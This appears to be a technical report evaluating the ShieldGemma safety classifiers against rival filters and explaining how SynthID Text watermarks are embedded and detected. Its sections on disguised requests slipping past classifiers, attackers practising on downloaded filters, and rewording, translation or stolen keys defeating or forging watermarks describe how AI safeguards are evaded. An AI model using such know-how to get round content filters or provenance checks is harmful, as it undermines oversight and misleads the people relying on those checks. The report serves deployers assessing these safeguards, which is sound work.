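The 9B model ranks texts about as well as Llama Guard 3 and better than Llama Guard 4, which is newer and larger. Its AU-PRC on the OpenAI set is the highest of all thirteen classifiers. But its average AU-PRC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, is 5 points below that of the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

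Most of the F1 gap comes from judging answers. On the three sets of prompts, the 9B ShieldGemma averages an F1 of 76.4, about level with the 8B Qwen3Guard at 76.0. On the three sets of answers it averages 72.7, while Qwen3Guard reaches 89.5.

ShieldGemma does better at avoiding false alarms. The 9B model passes more of the harmless prompts that look harmful than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard does. The 2B and 27B models pass nearly all of them, but partly because they flag very little. At a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma misses violations more often in these tests than it flags harmless content, although Google warns that it may flag too much.

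Lek and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual share of violations. The average gap was 11.9 percentage points for the 9B ShieldGemma and 19.8 for the 2B version, compared with 8.8 for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8 for the 8B Qwen3Guard. On a related measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the 9B ShieldGemma came third of the thirteen classifiers.

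### Harm outside ShieldGemma's policies

ShieldGemma's lowest scores come from a benchmark that mostly tests other things. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. They had language models write examples that break the rules in these documents and similar examples that comply, then ran 19 classifiers on them. Virtue AI, which sells such classifiers, partly funded the work, and two of the researchers list it as an affiliation.

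The 2B ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.0 on both finance and law, and the 9B model had 1.9 on finance and 2.8 on law. IBM's 3B Granite Guardian scored 90.4 on finance and 80.2 on law, while Microsoft's commercial Azure Content Safety service scored 0.0 and 0.6. The finance examples concern matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and the legal ones include forged documents and fabricated evidence. ShieldGemma has no policy against any of these, so the scores are a poor measure of how well it applies the rules it has. They still matter to a bank, which would need another classifier or a custom policy that it had tested itself.

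Social media is a fairer test, because its rules cover hate speech and harassment, which ShieldGemma is meant to detect. The 9B model's F1 ranged from 36.2 to 43.2 across three types of platform, and it caught only 29% to 35% of violations. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 74.3 to 76.0. Half of the examples are violations, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67. Social media rules also forbid things ShieldGemma's policies don't cover, such as misinformation and identity misrepresentation, which explains part of its shortfall but probably not all of it.

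The 2B model again did far worse than the 9B model, with an F1 of about 5 on social media. Kang and colleagues used the classifiers' plain verdicts with no adjustable threshold, so the problem of low scores that Lek and colleagues found may partly explain this result.

ShieldGemma has also been tested on misinformation, which its policies don't cover. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gave the 27B model prompts asking for false stories in eight languages. The model flagged 6% of the English prompts, between 2% and 5% in six other languages and none in Igbo. Since it has no policy on misinformation and the rate was low even in English, the test can't show much about how well it understands less common languages such as Urdu or Nepali.

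### Results for images

Two tests of ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, the public image set that Google also used, gave very different results. *KidsNanny* (2026), which introduces a rival filter for protecting children, reports an F1 of 76.7 on 1,054 images in the sexual content category, compared with Google's own figure of 64.2. Google had relabelled the images, which left fewer violations in its selection and made high precision harder to reach. *KidsNanny* also lists the threshold and the prompt as possible reasons for the difference.

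Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, tested ShieldGemma 2 on 2,037 UnsafeBench images and got an F1 of only 54.9 at a threshold of 0.5. UnsafeBench covers far more kinds of harm than ShieldGemma 2's policies do, so a lower score is expected.

People outside Google's usual test population also consider some images harmful that ShieldGemma 2 classes as safe. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South wrote prompts for image generators and marked the harmful results. Using its three default policies and a threshold of 0.5 for each, ShieldGemma 2 classed 55.5% of the images marked harmful as safe. That figure doesn't separate violations that the model missed from harms that its policies don't mention. A deployer serving these communities would miss both kinds without further policies.

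### How ShieldGemma compares with newer open classifiers

Mistral AI's tests were part of its work on Shieldstral, a 3B classifier for text and images. Mistral says in *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) that the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Shieldstral scores content much as ShieldGemma does, with one policy per query. But for an overall verdict, a Shieldstral deployer can list several categories in the instruction and ask one broad question. Google advises against doing this with ShieldGemma.

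All the scores in the next table come from Mistral, which makes a rival to ShieldGemma. They are average F1 scores, with a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and Shieldstral. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the text averages. The image averages cover three benchmarks.

| Classifier | Size | Checks | Adjustable policies | Text F1 | Image F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | 9B | Text | Yes | 54.7 | – |
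| ShieldGemma 2 (Google, 2025) | 4B | Images | Yes | – | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | 12B | Text, images | No | 69.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 8B | Text | No | 84.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | 20B | Text | Yes | 84.9 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (Nvidia, 2026) | 4B | Text, images | Yes | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral, 2026) | 3B | Text, images | Yes | 84.9 | 83.8 |

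ShieldGemma's text score is 29 points below Qwen3Guard's. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the same two models were only 8 points apart. The choice of benchmarks explains some of the difference, but the testers also got different results on the same benchmark. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers, Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 68.8 for the 9B ShieldGemma at a threshold of 0.5. Mistral AI's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports 54.0, though both groups measured 69.8 for Llama Guard 4.

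A likely reason is that testers have to make more choices with ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 has a fixed list of harms, but ShieldGemma users must supply the rule to check, and changes in wording can alter the score, as Google explains in the instructions for the 9B model. Deployers have to make the same choices, so a single published result is a weaker guide to ShieldGemma's performance than to that of a classifier with built-in rules.

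Shieldstral had another advantage in Mistral's tests. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe training on about 54 million examples, mostly from public safety datasets, with instructions adapted to how each dataset draws the line between safe and unsafe. They kept the test examples out of training. But a model that has learned a dataset's conventions will agree with its labels more often, and they describe one of the versions that they merged into Shieldstral as "well-calibrated to standard benchmarks". ShieldGemma had only 10,500 training examples before fairness augmentation, while Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million, according to the survey of classifiers in *TRACE* (2026). (The totals aren't strictly comparable, because Shieldstral's count includes the same text paired with different questions.)

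Even so, ShieldGemma does well on benchmarks that resemble its policies. On the OpenAI set, Mistral reports an F1 of 78.6 for ShieldGemma, ahead of Qwen3Guard and Nemotron (both 74.7) and not far behind Shieldstral (81.4). On prompts from WildGuardTest, which covers a wider range of harms, ShieldGemma scores only 46.0 and Shieldstral 88.1.

The two models differ more clearly in language support. Mistral lists twelve languages for Shieldstral, while Google offers the text version of ShieldGemma for English only. On the prompts in PolyGuard, a benchmark in 17 languages (unrelated to POLY-GUARD), ShieldGemma scores 33.8 and Shieldstral 84.6. It is unfair to fault ShieldGemma for failing in languages Google doesn't claim to support, but deployers whose users write in French or Arabic should still choose something else.

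Published comparisons differ on whether ShieldGemma can apply custom policies. *TRACE* marks it as unable to take custom risk categories, while Calvi and colleagues class it as adaptive. Its template accepts any written rule, but Google trained it on only six kinds of harm. Mistral trained Shieldstral to tell closely related rules apart, for example by showing it a text about violence and asking about kidnapping.

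Mistral tested this ability on 52 narrow categories that it had designed separately from those used in training. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard had 94.1. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is slower because it writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. For a deployer with unusual rules, these published results are stronger evidence that a model can apply such rules than the fact that its template accepts their text.

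### Requests in disguise

People may word a harmful request so that a classifier doesn't recognise it. Kang and colleagues tested the five classifiers they considered most advanced, which didn't include ShieldGemma. They took harmful examples that all five had correctly flagged, disguised them, and counted how many now passed as safe. On average, WildGuard missed 20% of the disguised examples and the 5B Granite Guardian missed 93%. The other three missed between 64% and 78%.

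Granite Guardian had been among the best on undisguised examples, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a filter will stop someone who is trying to get past it. Mistral warns that disguised inputs can make Shieldstral less reliable too. Open classifiers have a further weakness because an attacker can download a copy and practise on it unseen.

ShieldGemma did well in one study, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which placed filters in front of chatbots and sent them harmful medical questions, some heavily disguised. The 2B ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions and only 1.3% of ordinary clinical ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught a similar share of harmful questions but blocked 6.4% of the ordinary ones, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 46% of the harmful ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2B model's poor results elsewhere.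 Refusals by the chatbot may have helped, because the study reports its metrics for the filter and chatbot together. The low rate of false alarms is still encouraging for medical use.

### What the error rates mean for a small deployer

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, and 1% of them break its policy. Its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter catches 80 of the 100 violations but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so only 80 of its 575 flags (about 14%) are correct.

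If *b* is the share of messages that are violations, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Reading every flagged message at 30 seconds each would take nearly five hours a week. If the company lets the filter block messages automatically instead, the filter will block one harmless message in twenty. Closing accounts after a single flag would be worse, because six flags in seven are wrong.

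When violations are this rare, the false positive rate affects precision more than recall does. At the 1.3% false positive rate the medical study found, the same company would get 129 wrong flags, and 38% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. The company could lower the rate by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more of the 100 violations.

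The company needs examples from its own traffic to choose a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false positive rate with real users. The right threshold can also depend on which chatbot's answers are being filtered. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the gap between the first Llama Guard's confidence and its accuracy was 10.5 percentage points on answers from one chatbot and 49.4 on answers from another. A company that changes its chatbot should therefore check its threshold again.

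The false positive rate is fairly easy to estimate. Nearly all messages are harmless, so the company can run the filter on a random thousand and read the ones it flags. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the same thousand messages contain only about ten violations, and someone would have to read all thousand to find the ones the filter missed. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 60%.

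The company could also send flagged messages to a second classifier. If the second classifier had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. The combined filter would miss 36 violations instead of 20. In practice, two classifiers tend to misjudge the same messages, so precision would improve less than this.

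## How does SynthID Text put a watermark into text and find it again?

SynthID Text changes how software draws tokens from a language model's probabilities. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to give each candidate token a set of pseudorandom scores, called g-values. It then favours candidates with high g-values. Readers can't see this preference, because each chosen token was plausible. But someone with the key can calculate the same g-values from the finished text, and over a few hundred tokens the average g-value will be higher than chance would explain.

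Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in October 2024, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The method has two modes. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the "distortionary" mode makes the watermark stronger but slightly lowers the quality of the text, while the "non-distortionary" mode preserves quality.

### From the key to the g-values

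Suppose a model has written "The weather today is cold and" and is generating the next word. It gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "cloudy" 0.2. (The example is adapted from teaching slides on watermarking in Anthropic's Claude; Raschka, 2026.) Without a watermark, the software would pick one of the three at random with those probabilities.

SynthID Text first combines the watermark key with the last few tokens, here "today is cold and", to get a number called the seed. A pseudorandom function then turns the seed and each candidate into a g-value, which in the usual version is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The g-values look random to anyone without the key, but the same key, preceding tokens and candidate always give the same g-value.

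*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes one way to build such a function. Every token has a number in the vocabulary. The function multiplies each of the candidate's number, the preceding tokens' numbers and the key by a different large prime, adds the results and scrambles the bits. Each position has its own prime, so "cold and" gives a different result from "and cold". A small change to any input gives an unrelated output.

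The software calculates a separate set of g-values for each layer, and there are often about 30 layers. With 30 layers, the token "grey" has its own 30 g-values after "today is cold and", and these are the same every time it follows those four tokens under the same key.

The g-values depend on the preceding tokens, so an edit also changes later tokens' g-values. With a window of four preceding tokens, replacing one token changes the g-values at that position and the next four. Across 30 layers, the detector loses up to 150 g-values that carried the watermark. A shorter window would limit the damage, but the same contexts would repeat more often, which causes another problem, described below.

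### How the tournament chooses a token

The software could now run a literal tournament. It would draw candidates at random from the model's probabilities, so that "grey" filled about half of the places, and pair them off. In each match, the candidate with the higher g-value goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. The first round uses the first layer of g-values, the second round uses the second layer, and so on until one token remains. Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) explain in *MirrorMark* that a tournament with *L* layers starts with 2^*L* candidates. That is 8 candidates for three layers, but more than a billion for each token of text when there are 30.

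The software can calculate each token's chance of winning without running any matches. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for token *x*, *g*(*x*) its g-value in the first layer, and *G* the total probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. A match has two candidates, each drawn independently from the model's probabilities.

- If *g*(*x*) = 1, the token beats any opponent with a g-value of 0, which it meets with probability 1 − *G*. It wins half of its matches against opponents with a g-value of 1, which it meets with probability *G*. Its chance of winning is (1 − *G*) + *G*/2 = 1 − *G*/2.
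- If *g*(*x*) = 0, the token loses to every opponent with a g-value of 1 and wins half of its other matches. Its chance of winning is (1 − *G*)/2.

The token can enter the match as either candidate, so its total probability of coming out as the winner is 2*p*(*x*) times the chance above. That gives *p*(*x*)(2 − *G*) in the first case and *p*(*x*)(1 − *G*) in the second. (The sum also works when a token meets itself, because each of the two copies wins half the time.) One formula covers both cases:

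p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on the same rule in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* to make a watermark that can also reveal editing.

In the weather example, suppose that "grey" and "cloudy" have a g-value of 1 and "overcast" has 0. Then *G* = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the new probabilities are:

- grey: 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.65
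- overcast: 0.3 × (1 + 0 − 0.7) = 0.09
- cloudy: 0.2 × (1 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.26

They still add up to 1. "Overcast" has lost most of its probability, and the other two have each grown by 30%.

The two candidates in a second-round match are winners of separate first-round matches, so each follows the new probabilities. The software can therefore apply the same formula again, starting from 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26. If the second layer gives "grey" a 0 and the other two a 1, then *G* = 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35.

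| Token | Model's probability | g in layer 1 | After layer 1 | g in layer 2 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1485 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.4290 |

"Cloudy" won in both layers, and its probability has more than doubled. The software repeats this process for the remaining layers, then draws the token from the final probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for example, uses 31 layers and a window of four preceding tokens in its experiments.

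### Why the average stays the same

The watermark has clearly changed the probabilities in this example. It is "non-distortionary" because the changes cancel out on average over all the g-values that the tokens might have had. Three tokens can have eight different patterns of g-values in one layer, and all eight are equally likely:

| g of grey, overcast, cloudy | G | grey | overcast | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
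| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The same holds for any vocabulary. A token's g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *g*(*x*) averages 1/2. *G* is the total probability of the tokens with a g-value of 1, so it also averages 1/2. The average of 1 + *g*(*x*) − *G* is therefore 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, and the token keeps its original probability on average. Each layer has independent g-values, so the same argument applies to every later layer.

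The tournament preserves the model's token probabilities on average when two candidates enter each match, but not when three or more do. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the rarer token wins 10% of the time on average with two candidates per match and 11.8% with three. In the distortionary mode, larger matches favour high g-values more strongly, which makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes unlikely tokens more common.

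If the model gives one token a probability of 1, *G* equals that token's g-value and the formula leaves the probability at 1, so that token cannot carry a watermark. If the probability is 0.99, the chosen token has a g-value of 1 about 50.5% of the time after one layer, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A question with one correct answer also gives the software few choices to influence, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) warns that the watermark works less well on factual responses.

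### Why the software skips repeated contexts

The watermark's biases toward particular words average out only if the g-values are new each time. If a text contains "today is cold and" five times, the seed is the same each time, so the same next word is favored. An answer with many stock phrases could become noticeably repetitive.

SynthID Text deals with this by keeping a record of the contexts it has already used. When the same preceding tokens come up again, the software draws from the model's ordinary probabilities and adds no watermark at that position. Feng and colleagues restate the SynthID Text paper's theorem that, if the software skips repeats within one response, the probability of any complete response, averaged over keys, is the same as without a watermark. To extend the guarantee to a series of responses, the software has to keep the record across the whole series.

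When people ask the same question twice, the answers vary less if SynthID Text keeps no record of the preceding tokens from earlier answers. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point, each with a probability of 0.5. Without a watermark, two answers would differ there half of the time. After 30 layers with the same key and the same preceding tokens, they would differ at most about a tenth of the time, because the layers have moved nearly all the probability onto one of the tokens. Each answer on its own is as good as before, but the second is more likely to repeat the first. A longer record restores the variety but leaves more tokens without a watermark. The open-source package has a setting for the size of the record, which Neurohive's *SynthID* lists as `context_history_size`.

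The detector also has to skip repeats. Suppose an ordinary, unmarked text repeats the same five-token phrase twenty times. With 30 layers, the last token of the phrase contributes 600 g-values, but these are twenty copies of the same 30. If those 30 happen to be high, the text can look watermarked. Fernandez and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens only once.

### The live test on Gemini

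The mathematics guarantees that quality stays the same on average, and Dathathri and colleagues also tested this on real users. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The differences were tiny and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini noticeably worse, but weaker evidence about small effects, since most people never rate an answer and a thumbs-up applies to the whole response. For instance, if the watermark had slightly reduced the variety of answers to the same question, individual users would hardly have noticed. The ratings also don't measure how well Google could detect the watermark.

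In a separate study, Jiang and colleagues tested the quality of text with a watermark that builds on tournament sampling and also carries a hidden message. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. In 300-token texts, perplexity averaged 7.37 with a 36-bit message and 7.28 without any watermark, a difference well within the uncertainty of the two figures. Some rival watermarks with hidden messages did much worse, and one reached 32.8 with a 54-bit message.

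Google DeepMind now watermarks text from the Gemini app and website as the model generates it.

### Why later layers add less

In any layer, the winning candidate has a g-value of 1 unless both candidates have 0. Two different tokens both have 0 a quarter of the time, so the winner has a 1 three quarters of the time. But if both candidates are the same token, the winner has a 1 only half of the time, as it would by chance. The probability that two draws give the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ*p*(*x*)². The expected share of winners with a g-value of 1 is therefore:

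3/4 − 1/4 × Σ p(x)²

In the weather example the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the share is 65.5%. The share can't exceed 75% in any layer, and it only approaches 75% when the model has many options of roughly equal probability.

The first layer also weakens the second by concentrating the probability on fewer tokens, which makes the next pair of candidates more likely to be identical. Averaged over the eight patterns in the table above, the sum of squares rises from 0.38 to 0.43 after the first layer, and the expected share in the second layer falls from 65.5% to 64.2%. The decline continues until one token has almost all the probability and the remaining layers have little effect.

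Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Haste, Less Speed* that this happens with every non-distortionary watermark. Their proof uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. A non-distortionary watermark replaces the original distribution with one of many possible new ones, whose average is the original. A mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average, so the new distributions have, on average, no more entropy than the original, and usually less. Each layer of the watermark therefore usually leaves less entropy for later layers.

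Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of adding layers in texts of 250 tokens, with a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 10,000. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector caught 88.2% of watermarked texts with 20 layers, 88.6% with 25 and 88.4% with 30. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate fell from 85.5% with 25 layers to 83.2% with 30. A late layer with almost no signal still adds random noise, so it can make detection slightly worse.

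The remedy is to make each layer weaker. After each layer, the software mixes 80% of the new probabilities with 20% of the ones it had before. In the weather example, the first layer would then raise "grey" from 0.50 to 0.62 instead of 0.65. This leaves more uncertainty for later layers. The mixture is still non-distortionary, because both sets of probabilities have the right average. With 30 layers, detection rose to 90.5% on the Llama model and 87.4% on the Mistral model. The gain is modest, but the method requires no change to the detector.

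### Three ways to score a text

To check a text, the detector splits it into tokens and calculates each token's g-values from the key and the tokens before it. It doesn't need the prompt or the language model. It then tests whether the g-values are higher than expected by chance, using one of three methods that SynthID Text offers.

**The mean score.** The simplest method is to average all the g-values. In unmarked text each one is a coin flip, so the average should be close to 0.5. A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 200 × 30 = 6,000 g-values, if none of the contexts repeat. One coin flip has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of 6,000 independent flips has a standard deviation of

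0.5 / √6,000 = 0.00645

Suppose the text has an average of 0.52. This is 0.02 / 0.00645 = 3.1 standard deviations above 0.5, and about one in a thousand unmarked texts would score that high. With only 50 tokens, the same average would be 1.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and about 6% of unmarked texts would reach it. The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts because the noise shrinks as the text grows, while the effect of the watermark stays about the same.

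The mean score works well on text that nobody has changed. Feng and colleagues generated 500 watermarked texts in each of four set-ups, using small Llama and Gemma models and 30 layers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first 300 tokens were enough to detect all of them. (Editing and paraphrasing lower the rate.)

The calculation depends on the g-values of unmarked text behaving like fair coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues point out that this is true on average over all keys but not exactly true for any one key. A particular key might give slightly more 1s to common English phrases, so that ordinary text averages 0.505. In a 200-token text, that shift is less than one standard deviation and hardly matters. In a 20,000-token text, it would be nearly eight standard deviations, and the detector would flag a human author's work with high confidence.

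The researchers tried 50 keys for each set-up and kept the one whose results on 100 unmarked texts came closest to the theory. They then checked the error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A deployer who wants to check book-length texts for the watermark should probably do something similar.

The **weighted mean score** multiplies each g-value by a weight that decreases from layer to layer, because the early layers carry more of the watermark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the g-values of a 200-token text average 0.60 in the first ten layers and 0.51 in the other twenty. The plain mean is 0.54, which is 6.2 standard deviations above 0.5. If the first ten layers have a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0.5, the mean rises to 0.57. These weights also increase the noise by about 22%, but the weighted mean is still 8.9 standard deviations above 0.5.

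Fernandez and colleagues say the weighted score is more accurate than the plain mean, which agrees with the original paper. The benefit depends on how quickly the signal fades, which varies with the model and the kind of text.

A detector can also compare the whole spread of a text's token scores, not just their average, with the spread expected in unmarked text. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried eight standard statistical tests that do this on three watermarks, including SynthID Text. They found that such tests can detect more watermarked texts and are less affected by editing.

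The third method, the Bayesian score, estimates the probability that a text has the watermark. For each g-value, the detector compares how likely it would be in watermarked text with how likely it would be in unmarked text. In unmarked text, a 1 has a probability of 0.5. In watermarked text, it has a probability of 0.75 if that layer paired two different tokens, and 0.5 if it paired a token with itself.

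The detector doesn't have the model's probabilities, so it can't determine which of these happened. Jiang and colleagues explain that it learns from examples to estimate the chance of each, using a simple statistical model called logistic regression. The estimate for each layer takes into account the token's g-values in earlier layers. If the detector estimates a 60% chance that two different tokens met, a 1 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 in watermarked text, which makes it 1.3 times as likely as in unmarked text. A 0 has a probability of 0.35, which makes it 0.7 times as likely.

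The detector multiplies these ratios over all tokens and layers, according to *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026). If the estimate were the same for ten g-values, seven of them 1 and three of them 0, the product would be 1.3⁷ × 0.7³ = 2.15, so those g-values would be about twice as likely in watermarked text as in unmarked text.

The final step also needs a prior, which is the share of texts assumed to be watermarked before the detector examines any. With a prior of 50%, a ratio of 2.15 gives a 68% probability that this text has the watermark. With a prior of 10%, the probability is only 19%. A detector trained on equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts can therefore overestimate this probability when used where watermarked texts are rare.

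On its page for the *SynthID Text* research code, Google DeepMind describes the Bayesian detector as more powerful than the mean detector. The mean detector's advantage is that it needs no training. Jiang and colleagues found little difference between the weighted and Bayesian scores in their own watermark, but their g-values could be any number between 0 and 1. They note that the Bayesian score has a clearer advantage when g-values are either 0 or 1, the form most deployers would use.

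### What the open-source release contains

Google DeepMind and Hugging Face released SynthID Text in version 4.46.0 of the Transformers library. To use it, a deployer writes a short watermark configuration and passes it to `generate()`, the function that produces text from a prompt. All text from that call then carries the watermark. The model needs no retraining and its weights don't change, so a deployer can just as easily leave the watermark off.

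The configuration has two required parts:

- `keys` is a list of random whole numbers that together form the watermark key. Each number produces the g-values for one layer. Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 of them to balance detection against text quality, which fits with the finding by Chen and colleagues that detection levels off in about that range.
- `ngram_len` is the length of the token sequence that determines each g-value, counting the candidate itself. The suggested value of 5 therefore means four preceding tokens. Hugging Face explains that a larger value makes the watermark easier to detect but more fragile when someone edits the text. Longer sequences repeat less often, so the software probably has to skip fewer of them.

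Each deployer chooses its own key and has to keep it secret, because the method is public and only the key prevents others from imitating the watermark. Google warns in its documentation, quoted in Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, that anyone who obtains the configuration may be able to copy the watermark "trivially". Someone with the key could write a false statement and have a model rephrase it with the right g-values, so that it looks like the deployer's output.

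Detection takes more work than watermarking. For the Bayesian detector, Hugging Face advises collecting at least 10,000 examples, both watermarked and unmarked, and splitting them between training and testing. Google DeepMind says deployers must train a separate detector for each key. The training texts should resemble what the product will generate, so a company with a legal chatbot shouldn't train its detector on short stories. Several models can share a key and a detector if they use the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and the training set includes text from all of them.

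The finished detector classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. "Not watermarked" only means that the text doesn't carry this deployer's watermark. It could still come from a model that uses another key or no watermark.

Google DeepMind published its research code separately, with a notebook that demonstrates the watermark on Gemma and on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The code contains all three scoring methods, but Google DeepMind says it is not for production use. Neither package includes the key that Google uses for Gemini. A deployer can build a detector for its own chatbot's text, but can't use it to find out whether a student's essay came from Gemini.

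## How far can a SynthID Text detection be trusted?

A SynthID Text detector can miss watermarked text or flag text that has no watermark. It makes few errors of either kind on several hundred tokens of varied, unedited text. It misses most very short watermarked texts and many that someone has reworded or translated. False flags are rarer, but they do more harm when they lead to an accusation against a person.

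### How length and predictable wording affect detection

The table shows how detection improves as text gets longer, assuming a 30-layer watermark, plain mean scoring and an average g-value of 0.52 in marked text. The threshold in each row is the score that 1% of unmarked texts would exceed.

| Length in tokens | Threshold | Marked texts above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.530 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.521 | 45% |
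| 200 | 0.515 | 78% |
| 400 | 0.511 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.507 | over 99.9% |

Real texts are less uniform than this. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's original tests on text from the first-generation Gemma 7B. At 400 tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 85%, compared with 73% for the best rival. The rate is probably below 98% because the more predictable answers have g-values that average less than 0.52.

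Predictability depends partly on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival watermark from Meta, makes a similar point about modern reasoning models. Detection rates measured on small models from 2024 may therefore be higher than the rates for current models.

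Detection also depends on the deployer's sampling settings. In the weather example from the previous section, where the temperature is 1, the token that wins the first layer has a g-value of 1 in 65.5% of cases. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "grey" from 50% to 66% and reduces that share to 62.5%. At a temperature of 0.25, "grey" has a probability of 87% and the share is 55.9%, so the signal has shrunk from 15.5 points above chance to 5.9. A detector using only the first layer would then need nearly seven times as much text to reach the same confidence as at a temperature of 1.

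Many deployers also use top-*k* sampling, which draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. A small *k* weakens the watermark, and *k* = 1 leaves only one token to choose from, so the text carries no watermark.

### A forensic test on short texts

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark detections would stand up in court. They tested three watermarks, including the version of SynthID Text in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit from outside Google. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens each. The detector used the weighted mean score, reporting a watermark for scores above 0.53 and "uncertain" for scores from 0.47 to 0.53.

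The detector detected 6 of the 30 texts, or 20%, and was uncertain about the other 24. With so few texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

Tamim and Khan then had a small Qwen model reword the texts, and kept only the versions that stayed close to the original meaning. They report that 58 of 59 "initially-detected texts" lost the watermark. These were 59 reworded versions of the six detected texts, so they give less evidence of how the loss varies between texts than 59 separate texts would. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 reworded human-written texts (5.4%).

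The 20% detection rate is close to the 22% in the table for 50 tokens, so the study mainly confirms that 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, are too few. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that they need longer texts and larger samples. They also report that 93.6% of verdicts changed when they moved the threshold by 10%. A 10% shift from 0.5 is 0.05, and they describe the detector's operating range as 0.487 to 0.558, so most verdicts were bound to change.

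The study also can't show how well Google detects text from Gemini, because Tamim and Khan didn't have access to Google's own key, settings or detector. Their results apply to a deployer who uses a similar third-party set-up on short text without adjusting the threshold.

### What happens after rewording or translation

Google DeepMind (2024) wrote when announcing SynthID Text that the watermark performs well after cropping, small changes of wording and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Outside tests also found that thorough rewriting can greatly weaken detection, and some found large losses after milder changes.

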